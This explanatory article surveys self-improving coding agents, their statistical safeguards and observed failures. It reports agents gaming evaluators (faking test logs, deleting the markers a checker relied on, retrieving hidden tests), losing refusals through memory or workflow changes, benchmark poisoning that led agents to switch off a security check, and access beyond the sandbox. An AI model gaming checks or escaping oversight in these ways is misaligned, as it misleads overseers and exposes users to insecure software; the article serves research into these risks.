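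Other imperfections cause losses that stay within a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. If the agent always picks what it considers best but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, the worst loss in the first example is 0.2 points out of 10. The loss from mistaken beliefs about the world is also limited. Such an agent still avoids any change that looks harmful by its nearly correct standards, whereas a careless one may install a change it could have seen was harmful.

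These are worst cases, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that its errors do as much damage as possible. Still, Hägele and colleagues tested language models that made many erratic errors. Those errors look more like the carelessness that can build up than like a slightly wrong goal.

### Testing instead of proving

Nobody can prove much about a language model, so the people who build self-modifying systems test each change instead. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 named partly after Schmidhuber's design, accepts changes on the evidence of tests. Tests let some harmful changes through, and over many generations the chance of at least one adds up. If each generation has an independent 1% chance of a harmful change that nobody notices, the chance of at least one in 100 generations is

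$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

To bring this down to 5%, the chance per generation would have to be about one in 2,000.

In a real system, the generations are not independent, because the same model proposes the changes and the same tests judge them, so they share blind spots. If they were independent and each had a 1% chance of letting a harmful change through, the chance of at least one in 100 generations would be 63%. In the extreme case of dependence, there is a 1% chance that the tests have a flaw that lets a harmful change through every time, and otherwise they catch everything. The chance of at least one harmful change is then 1%, but the average number is still one, because the flaw would let through a hundred. Dependence can also make matters worse, because a change that weakens the tests makes every later harmful change more likely to pass, so the 1% would rise from one generation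 to the next.

Even if the rounds aren't independent, the chance of at least one harmful change is never more than the sum of the chances for each round. A developer who allows a 0.05% chance in each of 100 rounds therefore has a total risk of at most 5%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) follow the same principle in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They replace Schmidhuber's proof with statistical evidence of improvement, and accept a change only if the evidence is strong enough for its share of a risk budget that covers the whole sequence. They acknowledge that this guarantees less than a proof would. It also makes the system reject some real improvements, because a strict test requires a lot of evidence.

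Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a looser standard that limits the expected *share* of bad changes among those accepted, rather than the chance that any bad change gets through. Their method, TRUST, starts each round with one unit of play money and bets, task by task, against the hypothesis that the new version is unacceptably worse than the old one. If the hypothesis is true, the money shouldn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. TRUST accepts the change if the money reaches a threshold, such as 20 units. The threshold depends on how much of the error budget is left, how many changes the method has already accepted, and how promising a language model rates the new one.

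Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a "greedy" rule that accepts any change with a higher test score, much like the loops described earlier. They let agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash improve their own harnesses for answering questions and writing programs. On average, 45.59% of the changes the greedy rule accepted were not real improvements, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The largest drop in performance along the way averaged about 5 percentage points under the greedy rule and 0.05 under TRUST.

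The greedy rule does badly partly because scores are noisy and partly because it keeps reusing the same test tasks. Later changes become tailored to those tasks, which is another reason the rounds aren't independent. TRUST corrects for this, but its guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough. The guarantee also assumes that whatever proposes the changes stays the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that when a system revises its own method of choosing successors, any guarantee that held for the old method must be checked again. The survey calls it an open question how goals and safeguards hold up over long sequences of such revisions.

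A more basic limitation is that these methods test performance. A successor could answer every question as well as its parent did and still have a different goal, which would show only in situations the tests don't cover.

### Traits that pass through training data

A successor can also acquire traits that no one intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported one way this can happen, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design. The researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it produce something unrelated, such as a continuation of the number series 845, 778, 982. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no mention of cats. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too. It names the cat as its favourite animal and may even answer, "Purrfect! Cats,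 of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues then showed it in another small model, Gemma 3. Teacher and student have to be closely related, since Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. This requirement offers little protection in self-improvement, because a model that trains on its own output is as closely related to its teacher as possible.

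It isn't clear how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, successors trained in other ways may not inherit traits like this. The most reliable results are also the hardest to explain, because they came from OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models on customers' data.

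If the effect occurs in ordinary training, a trait could last for generations without any agent having a reason to preserve it. Good traits could be passed on this way as well as bad ones. But a developer who found an unwanted trait in one model couldn't rely on deleting every mention of it from that model's output before training the next model on that output.

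## How do programs that rewrite their own code work today?

Most self-modifying programs today change only their harness and leave the base model's weights alone, so a new version needs no training and can run as soon as its code is written. The best-known example is the agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, which uses tests to judge changes to its code, whereas Schmidhuber had required proof that a change would help. Earlier examples include the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), which used a program to write solutions and then revised that program based on how good the solutions were.

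### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The run starts with a deliberately simple agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool for running commands and another that can only view or overwrite whole files. The program then goes through 80 rounds, each of which produces one new agent:

1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. **Diagnose.** A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer.
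3. **Edit.** The parent makes the change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can handle those, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get a further 140.
5. **Admit.** The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is random but weighted. If an agent has solved a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its weight is

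$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}$$

A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Its weight falls as it produces working children, reaching 0.05 after nine. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

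Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested their agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, which an agent must fix well enough to pass tests it can't see. The agents' score on it rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages. The score there rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the base model during tests. The best agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and asked a model to pick the best one.

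One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing probably accounted for most of the cost, since running one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

### Removing the archive or the self-modification

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
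| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to matter most, because a bad edit would otherwise handicap every later version. The program can return to an older agent, or continue from a poor one that turns out to be useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents.

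In the third row, the starting agent makes every edit, so its descendants become better at programming but the agent doing the editing never improves. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the improvement therefore needed no recursion. Recursion may well explain the rest, because 51.3% of the agents that the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did the editing. But the full run cost about twice as much as the reduced ones, and the researchers reported repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%.

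SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, appeared a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine and always chooses its best agent so far for the next round of changes. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports that SICA went from 17% to 53% on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks by editing its own code. SICA struggled to find changes that were both new and workable, and a poor early idea could affect everything that followed. Much of its early progress came from faster file editing and lower costs, which benchmark scores hardly reflect.

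### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent with a high score may still produce weak descendants. Its design may leave no room for improvement, while a lower-scoring agent may have a tidy design that its descendants can build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, published later in 2025 by Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, therefore rates an agent by its whole *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

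The program adds up the successes $s$ and failures $f$ of every agent in the clade. It then draws a random number for each possible parent from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+s),\; \kappa(1+f)\big)$$

and edits the agent with the highest number. The distribution centres roughly on the clade's success rate and narrows as results accumulate, so a little-tested clade sometimes wins by luck and gets a chance to prove itself. The constant $\kappa$ sets how much luck is involved. Suppose that agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks, but its clade only 50 of 100, while agent B has solved 9 of 20 and its clade 60 of 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A (if both had equally many children), and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

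*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a theorem that a program with access to the true promise of each clade could, under certain assumptions, simulate the original Gödel machine. The real program can only estimate that promise from the tests so far. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the program scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, but it used a different model from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so we can't tell from the two scores which way of choosing parents is better.

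### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its diagnosis step, which uses instructions for o1 that its researchers wrote by hand specifically for programming. The design also assumes that when an agent gets better at its tasks, it gets better at improving itself. This is reasonable if the task is programming, but an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at editing code.

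Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into one program that can rewrite both. The editing part starts with a single instruction, to modify any part of the code. In one run, the system had to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, and to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. Its accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71%, although the zero is misleading because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. Its robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Without human customisation, the system roughly matched a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand, which scored 59% and 0.348. The differences were not statistically significant.

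One version of the program also added code to record every generation's scores, and another kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, it wrote that generation 55 had the best accuracy but was too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced, and suggested combining them.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that earlier systems mostly base each edit on one agent's failure at one task, which may have been an accident. Their system can also compare the same agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If an agent fails at a task where a distantly related agent succeeded, the failing agent reads a record of the successful attempt and tries to adapt the method to its own code.

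Liu and colleagues compared their Mendel Gödel Machine with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving both the same starting agent, the same open model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 68.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 78.3%. The two machines differ by only three tasks, which could easily be chance. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 93.2%. That larger gap between the machines is less likely to be chance, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs.

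### A working agent that changes itself

All of these experiments stopped after using a set budget. Ouroboros (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) is meant to keep changing while people use it. It can run improvement as a separate task, and finishing one improvement can start the next. It can also detect faults during ordinary work and start repairing them.

For each proposed edit, the program runs automatic checks, takes a digital fingerprint of the edit, has a panel of language models review it, and then checks the fingerprint again so that nobody can alter the edit after it is approved. The owner chooses one of three modes. The first blocks all edits to the program's own code, the second allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the system, and the third allows edits to those files too, subject to review.

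The longest public deployment, called Hope, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026. It talked to people through seven channels, including email and Telegram, and spent $110,600 on models, about $690 a day. When people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check. It also found by itself that its reviews of its own code kept failing because the material was too long for the model, so it wrote a new way to select the most important files. People can suggest changes, but Hope decides which ones to pursue.

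### Which of these are tools?

| System | What it can edit | What is fixed | What accepts a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its own code | Base model, benchmarks | Automatic verification; the best scorer makes the next edit |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code and prompts | Base model, diagnosis, tests, choice of parent | A rule: the child runs and can still edit code |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own code and prompts | Base model, tests, choice of parent | The search program; the clade's results decide who is edited next |
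| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure that makes edits | Base model, tasks, evaluator, number of rounds, usually the choice of parent | A rule: the child runs |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its own code and prompts | Base model, tests, the three ways of making an edit | The search program, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine |
| Ouroboros | Its code, prompts, tools and memory; governing files in one mode | Launcher, spending limit, stop command | A panel of models, under rules the owner sets |

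In all six programs, software proposes, tests, accepts and installs each change with no person involved, so they are agents by Karnofsky's definition. They also contain tools. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the o1 model only writes a recommendation, and a harness passes it to an agent that acts on it. Tallinn described this arrangement in 2011.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also resembles the process that Karnofsky thought could safely produce a tool, since it stops after 80 rounds and produces a finished program. But that program is an agent, because it runs commands. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not use any of the resulting agents outside the experiment, so people still decided what happened after the last round. Hope is closer to the endless loop because its improvement cycle never has to finish, although an operator can stop it with a command that the agent doesn't process.

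Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is harder to classify. Language models propose pieces of code, automatic tests score them, and the program builds on the best. One result was code that sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. AlphaEvolve works as an agent during the search but as a tool afterward, because the faster code can only help it once people use that code to train a new model. Its improvement still reaches the base model, which the six systems in the table do not change.

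### Do the gains compound?

*Hyperagents* comes closest to testing the strict definition in *From Grind to Grasp*, which requires gains to continue from one successor to the next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took systems that had improved themselves on paper review and robotics tasks and gave them the new task of grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze the part of each system that makes edits and measured how much it could improve the grader in 50 rounds.

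The original editing part typically left the grader's accuracy at 0%, while the improved ones raised it to 63%. To find the source of the gain, the researchers transferred only the editing part, which gave 62%, and then only the part that does the task, which gave 10%. So the systems had learned something general about making improvements, which is good evidence for one step of recursion.

The evidence for a second step is weak. In another experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the editing part keep changing and ran the system for 200 rounds. Runs that began with the earlier improvements reached 64%, and runs that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The head start apparently got the system to about the same level sooner, without taking it much further. The researchers think the result supports the possibility that improvements could compound,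 since gains are harder to make at high scores, but they accept that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

Benchmarks are also poorly suited to showing compounding, because no score can exceed 100%. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) puts this formally. If a system starts at a score of $V_0$ out of 1 and gains at least $\eta_t$ on average in round $t$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0$$

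so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. A system that starts at 20% has at most 80 points to gain, however good it becomes at improving itself. The paper argues more generally that a growing harness around an unchanging model will level off unless each gain stays above some fixed minimum.

A fairer comparison is the share of its failures that each system eliminated. Going by the scores in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), SICA eliminated 43% of its failures on SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine 38%. HarnessFix, which repairs a harness using records of its failed runs, started with a score of 45.3% and eliminated 22% of its failures. Live-SWE-agent, which writes itself new tools while it works, started with a score of 70.6% and eliminated 16%. This looks like diminishing returns at higher starting scores, even after allowing for the smaller room for improvement. But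 the systems differ in many other ways, and the Mendel Gödel Machine doesn't fit the pattern, since it eliminated 32% of its failures on SWE-bench and 86% on Polyglot.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a whole, but its account of when improvement feeds on itself is also useful for programs that rewrite their own code. It depends on how much each gain helps with the next, how quickly further gains become harder, and how long a gain takes to become useful. These programs are probably held back because they run out of easy changes, such as letting an agent edit part of a file, and the remaining gains depend on the base model. Delay is not the obstacle, since a new harness is useful almost immediately.

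### Better models and leaked answers

Switching to a better base model can improve an agent more than a run of self-improvement does. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds raised the score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting agent scored 32.0% when the researchers ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. The self-improved code added only 1.3 points with that model and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The improvements therefore barely carried over to other models on Polyglot, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that they do transfer.

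On SWE-bench, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the starting agent and 59.5% in the improved one, so the newer model brought no benefit until it had a suitable harness. The contributions of the harness and the model therefore can't simply be added together. Still, models have improved a lot. The starting agent in Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which used a fairly small open model, already solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks. That is more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved a year earlier, although the two experiments may not have started from the same harness.

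Ouroboros, a harness that largely developed itself, performs about as well as those that companies' engineers build, which is impressive, but so far it is not clearly better. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 83.8% for the best rival, but the rival used a different model. When Razzhigaev and colleagues matched the models, Ouroboros solved 58.2% of the tasks they compared on SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI's Codex solved 59.4%. On GAIA, a test of research with tools, Ouroboros scored 78.2% and Claude Code 78.8%. With the same model, Ouroboros scored higher than Claude Code on a test of learning from experience, 0.2301 to 0.1855.

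Some of the reported gains come from scoring the winning program on the same tasks that helped to select it. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on its 50 Polyglot tasks but only 16.5 on the full benchmark, nearly a third less. AIDE², another self-rewriting program, guards against this by keeping a change only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*.

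It is harder to say how much leaked answers contribute. Both benchmarks use public material, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that base models may have been trained on it. That would inflate both the starting and final scores, so it casts more doubt on an agent's final score than on its improvement. A more specific weakness of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that the model that diagnoses failures is given the hidden tests. The researchers found no hard-coded answers when they read the logs and edits. An agent that had improved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, a gain that memorised SWE-bench answers could not explain.

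## What has gone wrong when programs edited themselves?

An inflated test score misleads the people who read it, and in a self-modifying program it can also determine which version does the work from then on. Suppose the coding assistant's new search function has a fault that makes it skip every folder named "tests". The assistant will use the function in all its later work, and its successors will inherit it because they start from a copy of the code. When the assistant searches its own code to find out why its edits keep breaking tests, the search will miss the tests in those folders.

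Ordinary bugs can also last for years and spread from one program to another, but people usually look for them with software that the bug hasn't affected. A self-modifying program may have damaged its own means of finding the fault. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that developers check each change twice, once when the system accepts it and again when the successor reuses it. The second check is useful because a saved shortcut that was harmless in the task that produced it may cause harm in a later one.

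### A perfect score for a fix that didn't work

The first failure was in testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the base model in the Darwin Gödel Machine, sometimes faked tool use when the record of its earlier steps was very long. In one case it wrote that it had run six tests and all had passed, although it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by a company that helped develop the system, says these fake logs became part of the material the agent worked from. The agent later treated its untested changes as tested.

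The system's developers, Zhang and colleagues, tried to get it to solve this problem itself. They ran it for 150 rounds with a new score, averaged over three programming tasks. An agent could earn up to one point per task for not faking any tool use, and then up to one more for really using tools whenever it called the model. The agent's code added special markers to the log each time a tool really ran. A checker searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool.

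One agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 without cheating, after its ancestors had improved the logging and tried measures such as deleting claims about tools that had never run. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits. One of those edits removed the markers from the log, although the instructions said not to change them, so the checker could no longer detect when the model invented results.

It is hard to tell whether the model was trying to cheat. It couldn't see the checker's code, and a comment in the edit describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which could look like ordinary cleanup. The edit would have raised the score whether or not the model meant to cheat.

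Hiding the checker helped, since the researchers saw more of this behaviour when agents could read it. Keeping the checker fixed was not enough, because it relied on a log produced by code that the agents could edit. The most useful safeguard was the archive, which recorded every change. The researchers could look up what the top-scoring agent had done, although someone still had to read the edit and understand what the markers were for. All the agents ran in isolated containers with time limits, but these couldn't prevent a false score because the cheating happened entirely inside the container.

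Even an evaluator that nobody has tampered with can stop working when the base model improves. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports that agents in both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents could recover hidden tests and reference solutions from their project's history. In early runs of Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did so. Hyperagents' developers confirmed the flaw and the proposed fix. Roesner and Kohno suspect that the older models in the original experiments may never have exploited the flaw.

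Razzhigaev and colleagues found similar problems when they read the records of Ouroboros's benchmark runs. On Terminal-Bench, the agent had passed a weak test through an unintended shortcut in one of 445 attempts, and the researchers asked the benchmark's maintainers to count it as a failure. On SWE-bench Pro, both Ouroboros and its rival Codex had accessed reference solutions through web searches or project histories. Removing the affected tasks reversed the conclusion suggested by the raw scores. These agents weren't modifying themselves during the tests, but a self-modifying program that relied on the same scores would have based its changes on misleading results.

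### Losing caution while gaining skill

A change can pass a test fairly and still do harm if the test measures the wrong thing. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes in an unintended and undesirable direction. They studied agents that changed one of four things: their model's weights, their memory of past work, their tools, or their workflow (the order in which they do the steps of a task). They tested whether the agents had become less safe, mostly by making harmful requests and counting how often the agents refused or complied.

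In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and saved the strategies it had learned. In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to use a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, on programming exercises. Both agents became much more willing to write harmful software:

| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After a simple remedy |
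|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Complied successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Complied successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow made three independent attempts at each task and picked the best, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents had learned to do. When the request was harmful, the most detailed answer often looked best, and it was also the most dangerous. A reviewer who read the workflow would probably have approved it, because it looked harmless.

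The remedies in the table were extra instructions. Shao and colleagues told the first agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, and told the second to consider safety when combining answers. Both instructions helped, but neither agent became as cautious as it had been at the start.

Changes to the weights had a similar effect. Every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in the two models that were tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training. Another agent, which had learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had failed, stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites.

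Memory could also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and by round 60 it behaved much less safely. The researchers used only ten test questions for each check, so the exact size of the drop in safety is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

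The researchers found the same kind of mistake in a larger test with seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, a medical assistant remembered that reassuring people had worked well, so it told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases with such memories and in none without them. However, the researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the test measured how models respond to misleading experience, not how often they would accumulate it.

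The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might build a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, because the tool was faulty or because they used a sound tool carelessly. This figure isn't a comparison of the same agent before and after a change, so it doesn't show that building tools made the agents less safe.

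Two later papers support the general finding. One, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), describes agents that learned from experience in a simulated household and on the web. Attacks on them succeeded much more often after the first stages of learning, even though their memories came only from harmless tasks. No model returned to its original level of safety, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

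*SEABench* (2026), a set of tests designed to provoke such failures, gives a better idea of how much self-improvement increases them. Agents that had changed themselves failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for agents that hadn't. Self-improvement increased the number of failures by about a third, but most of the changed agents' failures would probably have happened anyway. The changed agents also completed more tasks in all but one combination of model and changed part, so a loop that accepts changes on task scores alone would have kept nearly all the changes.

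Agents can lose ordinary skills too, though less predictably. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents trade in simulated markets and save what they learned. In one test, the agents learned about one kind of market and then three others. Agents using eight of the nine methods for carrying experience forward forgot less than a control agent that saved nothing, though the control's results also varied between tests. Agents using the ninth method did worse than the control by 0.53 points on average and by 5.2 points in a comparison of the worst tenth of losses, so an average score can obscure serious damage in a few cases.

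The agents often produced better updates than the ones they kept, which suggests that how they chose which updates to keep held them back more than a lack of good ideas. No method reliably revised a rule after a market change made it wrong.

Running a fixed set of safety tests after every round would catch much of this decline, since that is essentially how the researchers found it. These tests would have to be separate from the ones the agent is trying to pass. They would miss anything they didn't measure, and sudden failures could do damage between checks.

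### Thompson's compiler

A fault can also enter through the material that a system learns from. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic version in a lecture in 1984. His example was a compiler that compiles itself:

1. Someone changes the compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords.
2. They change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
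3. They compile this version once, and then delete both changes from the source code.

The source code no longer contains either change, but anyone who rebuilds the compiler from it has to use the existing compiler, which puts both changes back. Even a careful reading of the source code therefore can't reveal them. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

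Roesner and Kohno asked whether a coding agent that produces its own successors could have a similar problem. They imagined an attacker who can supply the benchmark the agent practises on but can't change the agent or its base model. They wrote five short tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a standard security check. Switching it off was reasonable in the tasks' artificial setting. They also wrote a matching set of clean tasks that an agent could pass with the check on.

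After agents had improved themselves on either the poisoned or the clean set, the researchers gave them ten ordinary tasks, three times each. None of the tasks gave a reason to switch off the check. Hyperagents with Sonnet 4.5 switched it off in all 30 attempts after each of its two runs on the poisoned set, and in none after its two runs on the clean set. SICA with the open model Qwen3.5-397B gave the same results. SICA with Sonnet 4.5 also switched off the check in all 30 attempts after its one poisoned run. The agents had written the insecure shortcut into their own standing instructions and applied it even to tasks that did not call for it.

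The attack failed against the Darwin Gödel Machine as originally designed. Its diagnosis step uses a prompt requesting general improvements to the agent, so it didn't produce tools tailored to the poisoned tasks. The attack worked only after the researchers rewrote that prompt, and all 30 answers were then insecure in each of the two runs with Qwen3.5-397B. Even with the new prompt, it failed with Sonnet 4.5 and another model. The original prompt was meant to stop agents from specialising too much in the benchmark, and it seems to have improved security by accident.

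These success rates come from a favourable case. Roesner and Kohno began with five kinds of security flaw and dropped those that looked unpromising. The attack worked best with a familiar shortcut that the base model could already produce but normally didn't. A second flaw, which they chose after learning what made the first one work, appeared in 15 to 43 of 48 attempts, depending on the system. They ran each combination of system, model and benchmark at most twice. The experiments show that such contamination is possible, but not how common it would be.

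### Trying to remove the fault

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it continue improving on different benchmarks. The table gives the number of insecure answers out of 30 afterwards:

| Benchmark for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The matching clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
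| A general security benchmark, with one relevant task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last benchmark made much difference, and the researchers had to know what they were looking for to write it. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction completely. SICA kept a weaker version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

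Unlike Thompson's compiler, which puts its changes back, the agents' bad instructions do nothing to preserve themselves. They survive because ordinary tasks work just as well with the check switched off, so the agent never loses points for having them. The same thing could presumably happen without an attacker if an honest benchmark had the same quirk.

In another respect, these faults are easier to deal with. They were in readable code and instructions, and Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary security software to find them easily. Developers could also restore an earlier version from an archive, since the original agents kept the check on. But they would first have to know something was wrong, and many of the contaminated agents scored perfectly on the benchmark they were practising on. Developers would also lose every useful change made since then.

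Automatic review was less reliable. SICA's panel of three model-based reviewers approved the harmful instructions mainly because the instructions raised the score. When the researchers added a reviewer specifically for security, that reviewer approved the first such proposal and rejected the second. The researchers suggest giving a security reviewer a veto regardless of the score, and combining any outside benchmark with a permanent internal one for qualities the agent must not lose, such as security.

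### Faults in a working assistant

Hope, the long-running version of Ouroboros, shows how some of these safeguards work outside an experiment. By August 2026 it had made 1,085 changes to its own code and had written about 94% of them itself. Its reviewers had considered 1,522 attempted edits and had recently been blocking 63.5% of them. The block rate alone doesn't show how many rejected edits were harmful or how many harmful ones got through. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that model-based reviewers can share the agent's blind spots.

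Hope also keeps a register of recurring faults so that it can fix the cause of a whole class of errors instead of repairing each one. The register listed 40 kinds of fault and 659 recurrences, an average of about 16 each. Some of the recurrences probably happened before Hope had found a proper fix, but a program can apparently recognise its own mistakes and still keep making them for some time. In separate tests of Ouroboros's memory, saved lessons went out of date, and the agent sometimes applied lessons from the wrong subject.

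Keeping the agent isolated was also difficult. In older benchmark runs, Ouroboros had access to its operator's home folder, so when it retried a task it could leave files on the operator's real desktop. In another test, resetting a virtual machine changed its address, but the agent kept the old one and so could act on the wrong machine. The developers corrected both faults, but they say that fully isolating files requires stronger protection than a rule about which folders to use. Neither fault came from a self-edit, but isolation is supposed to contain the damage when a self-edit goes wrong.

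The most serious incident Razzhigaev and colleagues describe was the deletion of nearly all the work not yet saved to the program's version history, so it couldn't be restored from there. A rescue mechanism already in the code started before an operator reset the system.

The rescue was useful, but a program that can preserve its work before a reset might also preserve work that its operator wants to delete. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore separate the agent's own recovery mechanisms, which may change, from the operator's power to stop, replace or roll back the system. They recorded no case of the agent resisting shutdown, but Hope is a single system, and its own developers reported the results.

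## How much do people in the loop slow self-improvement?

Researchers found most of the faults in self-edited programs by reading logs and edits, which takes time. How much this slows self-improvement depends on how long the rest of the improvement cycle takes.

In a hypothetical ten-day cycle, eight days go to work that a machine can do, such as writing code and running tests, and two go to human decisions about what to try and what to keep. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its part shrinks to 0.8 days, so the whole cycle takes 2.8 days and is about 3.6 times faster. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast machine could make the cycle only five times faster.

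The table shows how much faster than the original ten days the cycle runs if people also take less time, or none.

| Time people take | Original machine | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 1× | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| Half a day | 1.2× | 7.7× | 17× | 20× |
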